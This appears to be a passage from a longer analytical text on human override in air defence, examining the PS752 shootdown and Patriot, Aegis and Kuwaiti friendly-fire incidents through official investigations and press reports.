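Unlike the nuclear commanders who lost contact in 1961 and 1962, an Iranian air defence crew fired on 8 January 2020, shooting down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran and killing all 176 people aboard. The crew expected an American attack, and its radar showed the airliner in the wrong place. According to Iran, the operator tried to report the target, got no reply and fired, although his orders were to hold fire in that situation.

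Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations. Iran published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had no access to the crew or the launcher, so a team of Canadian officials compared Iran's claims with public evidence and classified intelligence. Global Affairs Canada published their findings in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

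### The night of the attack

On 3 January, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops used, and expected the United States to hit back. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army, had moved mobile missile launchers to temporary positions around Tehran. One was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles.

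Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said afterwards that the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned all units. No American strike took place, so if he was right, the crew had received several false alarms from its own side before it saw the airliner.

Iran kept the airspace over Tehran open. Its military rated the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an enemy as low. Its only precaution for these flights was to require, from about 4 a.m., that each get military clearance before starting its engines.

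The table lists the main events in Tehran time, as Global Affairs Canada reported them. Iran's July 2020 report puts some of them two or three seconds later, within its stated margin of error.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The Tor arrives at its position west of Tehran |
| 04:54 | By Iran's account, the crew moves the Tor about 100 metres and its radar becomes misaligned |
| 05:00 to 05:39 | Four airliners take off and pass safely |
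| 06:07 | By Iran's account, the crew switches the Tor from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects PS752 |
| 06:14:19 | By Iran's account, the operator reports the target, but the message does not arrive |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The first missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
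| 06:18:23 | PS752 crashes |

PS752 was scheduled to leave at 05:15 but left late because the airline had to unload baggage to reduce the aircraft's weight. If Iran's account is right, the flight would have passed while the Tor was on standby had it left on time.

### A wrong bearing

A Tor's crew must align the system with north so that its screen shows targets in their true directions. An alignment error rotates the whole picture around the launcher. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's July report, *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), put the error at 107 degrees and attributed it to the crew's failure to follow the alignment procedure. The final report changed the figure to 105 degrees.

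PS752 was southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest. The operator's screen showed it to the west-southwest, at 250 degrees, and flying northeast towards Tehran. The error calculated from the July figures is 107 degrees for the aircraft's bearing but 103 for its course, so its exact size is uncertain. Either error would have made an airliner leaving the airport look like something arriving from the direction of Iraq.

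The rotation did not change the target's distance, speed or height. A Tomahawk, the best-known American cruise missile, flies low at about 880 km/h. A Boeing 737 two minutes after take-off is climbing, typically at around 500 km/h. The operator might therefore have noticed that the target was slower than a Tomahawk and climbing. But Global Affairs Canada could not establish how precisely this launcher showed altitude, and screens of this type usually mark every unidentified contact with the same icon, whatever its size.

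Other ways of identifying the airliner might also have failed. Russian equipment for querying aircraft may use a different radio band from civil transponders. The Tor has a television camera that could have picked up the airliner's flashing lights, but background light near the horizon can make them hard to see. Some armies draw civil air routes on the radar screen by hand. With the picture rotated, PS752 would have appeared well away from its route, which could have made it look more suspicious.

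The machine therefore gave a wrong position because a person had set it up wrongly. Neither investigation found that the software had labelled the track a cruise missile or recommended firing. The operator himself identified the track as a missile and decided to fire. He had no machine recommendation to refuse, so the case tests human override less directly than it tests how a person acts with misleading information, a warning of attack and no one to ask.

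### The unanswered message

The operator was supposed to report targets to a coordination centre, which would verify them and give any order to fire. Iran's final report states that his message about PS752 did not reach the centre and is missing from its recordings. Global Affairs Canada could not confirm that he had sent one. The message would be missing from the recordings whether the network had failed or he had never called.

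Hajizadeh suggested that the network was clogged or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack, and Tehran's military prosecutor said there were no solid grounds for theories of hacking or disruption. The team thought overload was more likely, either because the system had too little capacity or because staff at the centre had too many reports to process. A general breakdown should have affected other launchers too, but Iran has not said whether it did.

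If the operator got no reply because the network was overloaded, the silence was poor evidence of an attack. An alert that makes every crew look for missiles also makes them all report at once, which can overload the network whether or not missiles are coming. The alert would then have been a common cause of the mistaken identification and the loss of contact, like the power surge in the earlier Bayes example. No published account records what the operator thought the silence meant.

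He fired the first missile 20 seconds after the message. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* mentions failed "attempts" to contact command, but the official timeline lists only one. He may not have known whether he had lost contact or was waiting for a slow reply. He was isolated for far less time than the crew of B-59, who had hours to wonder whether war had begun.

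A working connection might have saved the aircraft. Janes suggests that the centre could have recognised the alignment error because it had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier. But that interval matches the control tower's take-off clearance. According to the times in the July report, the air defence centre had approved the flight about 20 minutes before the operator's message. Iran has also not established that this was the centre he was trying to reach.

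### A rule with no lock behind it

Iranian procedure was to hold fire by default. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran states that operators who cannot reach the coordination centre and receive no order to fire "are not authorized to fire", a rule it describes as another layer of protection against error. Global Affairs Canada found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator had no approval to fire. Its team thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual that night, but was very unlikely to have delegated it to an individual operator.

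The rule suited the situation well because the crew could follow it without a working radio and without correctly identifying the aircraft. But by Iran's account, the operator could launch without a code or signal from the centre, so nothing physically prevented the operator from breaking the rule.

The target also appeared to be heading towards the launcher, because the rotated picture still correctly showed it getting closer. Unlike the American rules, the rule Iran described has no exception for self-defence, though Iran has published only a summary of its procedures.

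The operator fired twice without permission. Air defence crews commonly launch two missiles in succession and then check the result, but he fired one, saw the target continue, and fired again 30 seconds after the first launch and 13 seconds after the first explosion. No published account mentions another attempt to reach the centre between the launches.

The first missile was probably enough to bring the aircraft down. The final report's statement of cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021), refers to the first warhead detonating near the aircraft. The Tor displayed a message that the second missile had failed. The Canadian team's video analysis suggests that the second missile did explode, but the team could not establish how much damage it caused.

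A Tor normally has a crew of three or four, including a vehicle commander. Iran's final report covers only the operator's actions, so it is unclear whether anyone else in the vehicle agreed with him, objected or had time to react. If Iran relied on other crew members to prevent an unauthorised launch, that safeguard failed too.

### Ten seconds to decide

Hajizadeh told a press conference on 11 January that the operator had "10 seconds to decide" whether to shoot. According to the official times, the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the target, or 45 seconds by the July report. These times do not support the claim that the crew had only 10 seconds.

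The ten seconds might be one part of that period. According to the July report, the operator analysed the target and classified it as a threat after sending his message, which would have left him at most 20 seconds for that judgement. He could have spent half of that waiting for a reply. The Canadian timeline places the start of his analysis at detection, which would have given him the full 43 seconds.

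The crew could also have changed its mind after firing, because a Tor steers its missile with instructions from the ground. Experts told the Canadian team that an operator could probably prevent a hit by cutting off the guidance at any point before the missile reached its target. The first missile flew for 17 seconds and exploded a minute after the airliner was detected.

Hajizadeh's figure exaggerates how rushed the operator was, but the operator was still under time pressure. A cruise missile flying at 880 km/h covers 12 km, the lower estimate of the Tor's range, in about 50 seconds, and the crew would have had to fire well before then to intercept it. An operator who took a full minute over every target would have let some real missiles through.

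### Expectation, automation bias and training

The best-supported explanation for the mistaken identification is that the crew expected an attack. The network had reportedly warned of cruise missiles, and the target seemed to come from the direction of Iraq, where Iran had just struck American forces. Crews also know that an attacker is likely to destroy air defences first. The experts consulted by Global Affairs Canada added that if the operator had been assigned a sector to watch, the misalignment could have made him focus on targets that seemed to come from Iraq rather than on signs that this one was an airliner.

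The wrong bearing also removed the most obvious innocent explanation, because the operator's screen showed the aircraft coming from somewhere other than the airport. Nine airliners had left the airport in the previous four and a half hours, so anyone who saw an unidentified aircraft climbing away from there should have assumed that it was the tenth.

Automation bias may have contributed. If the screen clearly showed the target's speed and climb, the operator relied on its displayed direction and disregarded evidence that it was not a missile. This would resemble the experiments in which students followed an automated aid that their gauges contradicted. But he had no obvious reason to doubt the bearing, and crews have to trust their radar's alignment most of the time. He may have read too much into one piece of data rather than trusted the equipment too much. Investigators would need to know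 exactly what he could see to tell which.

There is little evidence about the crew's training. Canadian officials obtained information that the operator might have been a trainer on the Tor, but they did not confirm it. If he was, inexperience with the equipment is a weak explanation for the shootdown, although someone in the crew still seems to have skipped or botched a basic alignment procedure. Even a trainer who knew the equipment thoroughly might never have operated it while expecting an attack.

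These explanations address why he thought the airliner was a missile, but not why he fired without an order, which the rule required however sure he was of an attack. He might have decided that saving the city mattered more than obeying. He might also have assumed that silence meant he could act, or fired before he thought about the rule. Iran has not published testimony that would show which of these happened.

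### The operator and his commanders

Iran's final report names four errors: the misalignment, the failed communication, the misidentification and the unauthorised launch. Its investigators treated the military's actions as outside their scope, so the report describes what the operator did wrong but does not examine how his superiors trained or supervised him. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, an independent accident investigator, disagreed with that exclusion.

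Global Affairs Canada concluded that a properly functioning command would have prevented the attack. The unit should have been exchanging target information with its immediate superiors by voice or data link, and a 105-degree error should have been obvious when they compared directions. The Canadian team estimated that the Tor was probably operational for six hours, during which commanders had many chances to notice the problem and stand the unit down.

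Four other flights left between 05:00 and 05:39. FlightGlobal called it a "hazy aspect" of the case that the crew had singled out PS752 when other flights were operating. Iran's explanation is that the Tor was on standby until 06:07. If so, PS752 was the first departure its radar could have tracked after the move.

The Canadian team found this hard to believe, because an air defence force on its highest alert would be unlikely to leave a launcher on standby for over an hour. It also questioned whether moving the launcher 100 metres would have upset the alignment. A launcher that travels by trailer usually has to be switched off and realigned, but one that drives such a short distance under its own power normally does not. The team thought that the error could have existed since midnight, and that the crew very likely tracked earlier flights and discussed them with its command.

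The Canadian account also has a problem. If the operator had reported earlier airliners in the wrong place, his command would have seen nothing at the positions he gave. Command would have had to miss or ignore this mismatch several times and still persuade him not to fire. That is possible on a busy night, but the published evidence includes no record of such a conversation.

If the conversations happened, they would be the best evidence in this case that contact with superiors affected whether the crew fired. The same crew, with the same faulty information, would have held fire while it could reach its superiors and fired when it could not. If Iran's account is right instead, we can learn nothing about the crew's judgement from the earlier flights.

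More senior officials also increased the danger. They put launchers on high alert beside an international airport, left the airspace open and did not warn airlines. Iran had reason to know the risk because the USS *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. After PS752 was shot down, Iran's military repeated the risk assessment with the crew's errors included and still concluded that the flight had been safe to fly.

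The military clearance for departing flights could protect an airliner from the Tor only if the crew knew about it, and Iran has not shown that they did. If the crew used the same link to identify aircraft and get permission to fire, one communications failure would have cut the operator off from both the information that could correct him and the superior who could stop him. The last safeguard would then have been the rule against firing without permission, which worked only if the operator followed it.

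Canada's criticism of the command is compatible with Iran's finding that the operator broke the rule. Iran's military prosecutor also seems to have looked beyond the operator, since he announced indictments against ten people "who were at fault". By June 2021 Iran had not revealed who they were or what each had done.

### Evidence that only Iran holds

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Bulldozers were at work on the crash site within hours, and foreign investigators never got to examine the wreckage where it fell. PS752 Justice (2023), an association of victims' families, also criticises Iran for failing to secure the site and for delaying the analysis of the flight recorders.

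The launcher's recorders would be more useful for understanding the crew's decision. They might show when the radar was on, whether the operator sent a message, and what speed and height appeared on his screen. Iran has not given outsiders access to them. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*, Canada's appointed expert could review the information Iran released and monitor the investigation's progress. International rules prevented the board from passing what it learned to the Canadian forensic team.

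The Canadian findings rest partly on classified intelligence that readers cannot check, and the government that published them was preparing to seek reparations from Iran. Many of the findings are also inferred from how air defence units normally work, and this unit may have been working differently that night.

Even the operator's belief that he was shooting at an enemy is disputed. In May 2021 an Ontario court ruled, in a case that Iran did not defend, that the attack was probably intentional. If he knew the target was an airliner, the shootdown had nothing to do with recognising a false alarm. A month later, Global Affairs Canada concluded that he had likely misidentified the aircraft, and found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the attack. Its view deserves more weight on this point because its team had access to classified intelligence and the Canadian government had little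 reason to excuse Iran.

In July 2020 the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran wrote that military measures had reduced the chance of a similar event to an "improbable level". Iran had not described those measures by the time of the Canadian report. They could include a physical lock, or they could be only a stricter version of the rule that the operator broke.

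## Patriot and Aegis crews that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

The operator who shot down Flight PS752 decided for himself that the airliner was a missile. American crews have made similar mistakes with Patriot and Aegis, which automate more of the identification. In the two Patriot cases, both from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system wrongly reported a missile and nobody stopped the shot. On two Aegis cruisers, USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and USS *Gettysburg* in 2024, the crew's own mistakes played a larger part.

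| Aircraft | Shooter | What the crew took it for | Who or what fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot battery in Kuwait | Anti-radiation missile | The crew | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Patriot battery in Iraq | Ballistic missile | Reportedly the system, in automatic mode | 1 |
| Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988 | USS *Vincennes* | F-14 fighter | The crew, on the captain's decision | 290 |
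| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | USS *Gettysburg* | Anti-ship cruise missile | The ship, on the captain's decision | 0 |

### A Tornado classified as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had statements from British and American witnesses.

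The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions. It appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent a coded identification query and got no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire on such a missile in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide.

Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to its identification query. The Army had given it criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. A Tornado descending towards its base with a transponder that wasn't working met these criteria. The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its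 flight path changed.

According to the inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry described this crew as fully trained, but said their training had focused on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

The battery was also partly isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, using the word as Army doctrine does, to describe the unit rather than the weapon. The crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

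Besides denying the battery crew the wider air picture, the missing equipment may have made it harder to check the aircraft's identity. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted identification code, called Mode 1, alongside the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, and the inquiry suggested that the poor connection to headquarters had made them harder to obtain. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, however, because its transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew, which could have disabled both modes.

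This case resembles the hypothetical battery with the dead radio. A machine reported an attack, the crew believed it, and they could have prevented the shot by doing nothing. The main difference is that this crew still had some contact with others. The summary does not record whether anyone used the relay during that minute, and the self-defence rule did not require it. More information would probably have helped the crew more than a superior's permission.

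Bode and Watts regard the interaction between operator and machine when a weapon is used as the decisive part of human control, more important than choices made during development. The Patriot crew that shot down the friendly Tornado made the final decision, but other people had already chosen the missile criteria, the self-defence rule and the training, all of which favoured firing. Unlike the Iranian operator, the crew was following its rules when it fired.

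### A Navy jet and a phantom missile

On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles hit the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White as he returned to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, killing him instantly, according to The Register (2004). In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes the Patriot battery's role, drawing on interviews with John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory.

After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby, which prevented the system from firing. On 2 April the battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because Patriot radars were interfering with one another. A battalion officer ordered the battery to switch its launchers to ready. According to Scharre, nobody ordered it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. White's aircraft was in the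 area where the missiles searched for their target.

Standby kept the Patriot launchers from firing by default until someone lifted it. The people involved seem to have treated getting ready and firing as separate decisions, as they would have been in manual mode. When Strategic Air Command sent its bombers to the runways in 1961, the crews still needed another order before they could attack, but the Patriot launchers needed no further order once they were taken off standby. Contact with headquarters did not help either, because headquarters gave the order that released the launchers.

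In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. The board blamed a series of human and machine failures and found the system's protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission, according to Kahn and colleagues' comparison of Patriot and Aegis.

The board's published summary also shows how much the war differed from the conditions Patriot was designed for. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. The two shoot-downs amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the eleven targets that Patriot engaged, or 18%. As in the earlier Bayes calculation, real attacks were so rare that even a low error rate per flight made a large share of engagements mistaken.

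The Army asked Hawley to study the human side of these failures. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated tasks without thinking enough about what this left for the crew to do, and had then trained crews in routine drills instead of judgement. Earlier tests had revealed misclassified tracks, a problem the Army had not adequately fixed. He concluded that a semi-automatic system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

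The Tornado case supports Hawley's point, because a person approved that shot but added little of their own judgement to the machine's output. White's death was a different failure, since by Scharre's account nobody approved a shot. A better-trained crew might have doubted the false track, but it would also have needed to remember which mode the battery was in.

### What the crew of the Vincennes saw and reported

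The Aegis system's information was much better on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before.

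Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recorded data. Two differences mattered most:

- **Altitude:** crew members said that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The recordings showed it climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit, when it was above 12,000 feet.
- **Identity:** a sailor reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings showed only a code of the kind that airliners use. The inquiry thought the sailor had left his query equipment pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

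The Navy inquiry only partly supports the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis measured the climb correctly and received the right transponder code, but its radar could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and military aircraft can transmit that kind of code too. Aegis did not recommend firing. The crew disregarded accurate data that was good evidence of an airliner, but it did not override a civilian identification, because Aegis had not made one.

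The inquiry suggested that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read its screens. Once someone had reported an F-14, others seem to have interpreted new information to fit an attack, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him. But a sailor had checked the airline schedules and missed the flight. Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, and the schedules and the ship used different time zones.

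Poor display design may also have contributed. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small screen. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, they had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, recommended adding altitude to the large displays.

Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway of the Naval Postgraduate School later suggested another cause of confusion. The airliner's track number changed when the system merged the *Vincennes*'s track with one from another ship. Its old number then went to an American military aircraft that was descending more than 100 miles away. An operator who was asked about the old number could have read out the military aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. This could plausibly explain at least some of the altitude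 reports, though nobody has established that it happened. If it did, Aegis worked correctly only in the narrow sense that it did what it was designed to do, because the design made this mistake easy.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, far longer than the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. He told the task force commander that he meant to shoot if the aircraft kept coming, and the commander agreed, provided that the ship warned it first. The ship sent warnings, but the airliner did not respond. The commander relied on what the *Vincennes* told him, so his approval was not an independent check.

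Captain David Carlson, whose frigate USS *Sides* was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, wrote in 1989 that he had judged it not to be a threat. By his later account, he was astonished to hear that the *Vincennes* meant to fire, but supposed that the more advanced ship had information he lacked. If he remembered this correctly, Aegis's reputation discouraged a correct objection even though the system had not identified a threat.

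### The Gettysburg and its missing friendly signals

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook friendly fighters for missiles. The ship was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, hours after the strike group's first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. As American jets came back to land, the crew fired a missile at one F/A-18 and, about a minute later, a second missile at another F/A-18.

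The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile reached it. The second crew decided to wait a moment longer, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them after its motor burned out.

The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two systems most likely to reveal a friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down that evening from about six until just after nine. It was back before the shooting began at about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, but it had a record of dropping out. The equipment that queries aircraft to identify them also failed intermittently.

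The crew on duty did not know about the query fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship fights, while the jets were returning. The new operators saw the contacts as unknown, though "multiple data points" should have shown they were friendly. Observers on the *Gettysburg* also believed that every American aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unknown object flying towards the carrier could well have been a missile.

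Several other sources of information were impaired. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the pilots conflicting information.

According to the published accounts, the system marked the jets as "unknown", and people judged them to be missiles. The accounts do not describe an automated warning that they were missiles. The crew still relied too much on automation, because they gave weight to the absence of a friendly signal from equipment that was not working properly. The investigators referred to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the query system were functioning. This mistake resembles the errors of omission in the cockpit experiments, except that here the missing signal also led people to act.

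The investigation put most of the blame on the ship's captain, Justin Hodges. It called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). It also concluded that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. He could reach his superiors, and had contacted them earlier that night to question a decision to reassign strike aircraft to air defence. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

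The published accounts do not mention anyone aboard the cruiser objecting before the first launch. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup on the cruiser", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, so the two crews had little practice correcting each other.

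After the first shot, someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, an officer who could order a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or unheard. Both reports could be true if other people made those calls. An order would have had to arrive within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second.

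The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it, and the public version of the investigation does not explain why. This could be a successful override, but the jet might equally have moved out of range, or the warning might have reached the crew in time.

Navy officials told The War Zone that the query fault affected other ships too, and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the incident. Better software should reduce the number of friendly aircraft marked as unknown. But crews will also need to know when an identification system has failed, because an operator who knew the query equipment was unreliable would have had a reason to give less weight to a missing reply.

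### Three American fighters over Kuwait

A person choosing targets with less automation can make the same mistake. In March 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's first statement attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation (Schogol, 2026, *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*).

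Later reports blamed a fighter pilot instead of a ground battery. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles after the F-15s appeared on local radar. An Iranian drone had killed six American service members in Kuwait shortly before the shoot-down. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also attributes the shoot-down to a Kuwaiti jet and says Central Command declined to comment.

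If these reports are right, the pilot fired at three aircraft in succession without realising that they were friendly. Public accounts do not establish whether he saw them himself or relied on radar controllers, so the incident cannot show how a pilot's own judgement compares with an automated system's. It does suggest that removing the automation would not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

### Two armed forces, two attitudes to automation

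Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare Patriot and Aegis because the systems have similar capabilities but the Army and Navy governed them differently. In their account, the Army relied more on the machine. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy relied more on people, with several qualified sailors working on each identification and training that warned them about equipment failures. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies shape how its operators rely on automation, and that either approach can end in disaster.

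The second half of that conclusion is well supported. The first half is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish that policy made the difference. Patriot crews had very little time because they had to defend against ballistic missiles, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* thought they were facing an aircraft. Stress, the quality of the displays and the number of friendly aircraft also differed. And because all the incidents ended in a mistaken shot, they can't be used to determine which service made such mistakes less often.

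The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it cannot show how that crew was trained. It also tells sailors that if time is short and they cannot get the correct response to a query, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This advice reflects distrust of the equipment, but it does not lead to restraint. A commander in the invented battery who followed it would fire on the airliner.

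The *Gettysburg* incident makes the contrast harder to maintain. It happened aboard an Aegis ship a month after the comparison appeared, and investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. One incident does not prove that the Navy's attitude had changed since the 1980s, but it suggests that a service can emphasise human decisions in training and still have a crew that fails to question its equipment.

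It might be more useful to distinguish these arrangements by the kind of error each leaves the crew to catch. The Patriot crew in 2003 needed to doubt a specific false report, the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to check a colleague's claim against accurate data, and the crew of the *Gettysburg* needed to notice that a normal source of information was missing. Training people to distrust the machine would have helped the Tornado's crew, but it could have made the crew of the *Vincennes* even less willing to believe the altitude on its screens.

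### The shots that crews did not take

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that human override usually fails, but accident reports cannot show that. The override rate is the share of mistaken attacks that operators stop:

override rate = successful refusals / (successful refusals + mistaken shots)

Investigators learn of mistaken shots because people die or aircraft are lost. A wrong decision to hold fire also leaves a record, as in 1987, when the crew of the *Stark* did not shoot at an Iraqi jet and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. But when a crew correctly holds fire on an aircraft that the system has mistaken for a missile, the aircraft lands safely and there may be nothing to investigate.

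We can't work out from the two Patriot shoot-downs in Iraq how often crews stopped the system's mistakes, because we don't know how many times it falsely reported a missile. Suppose, hypothetically, that it did so once in every 1,000 of the 41,000 coalition sorties. Two of those 41 false reports led to shoot-downs, so crews would have stopped about 95% of them. At one in 10,000, there would have been about four false reports, and crews would have stopped half. If the only false reports were the two that led to shoot-downs, crews would have stopped none.

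A few possible refusals to fire are on record. The Register quotes a witness who described a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a room shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" This might have stopped a shot, though the anecdote does not establish that anyone was about to fire. If it did, the intervention came from outside the room, and an isolated crew could not count on such help.

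Another Patriot battery targeted an American F-16 on 25 March 2003, and the pilot fired on the battery's radar, according to FlightGlobal. Kahn and colleagues say the pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy missile system. The battery had not fired at the F-16, perhaps because its crew decided to wait or because they did not have time before the pilot attacked.

The *Sides* is a better example of sound judgement, because its commander, Carlson, looked at the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down and did not consider it a threat. But no machine was recommending an attack, so he had nothing to override. The third jet near the *Gettysburg* might be the best example of an override, but the Navy has not explained why the ship did not fire.

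The *Vincennes* inquiry also includes rare evidence of encounters that ended peacefully. In the month before the shoot-down, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, of which most were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to commercial flights. Crews evidently could let potentially hostile aircraft pass without firing on them. These figures do not give an override rate, though, because a challenge is a request for an aircraft to identify itself, and many of the crews may never have believed they were under attack.

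Armed forces could get closer to a real rate by using the data that modern air defence systems record. Analysts would need to find every friendly or civilian track that the system labelled as hostile, then establish whether the crew had authority to fire and why it did not. They would also need to count separately the tracks that someone outside the crew corrected. Secrecy would be an obstacle, as would the risk to careers, because a crew that reports a near miss might have to admit that it almost killed somebody.

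Even complete recordings would not always distinguish a crew that refused to fire from one that reacted slowly. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had taken longer to decide, the computer would probably have changed its classification and the aircraft would have flown on. The recording would show that the computer had mistaken the aircraft for a missile and that the crew had not fired, but not whether anyone had doubted the classification.
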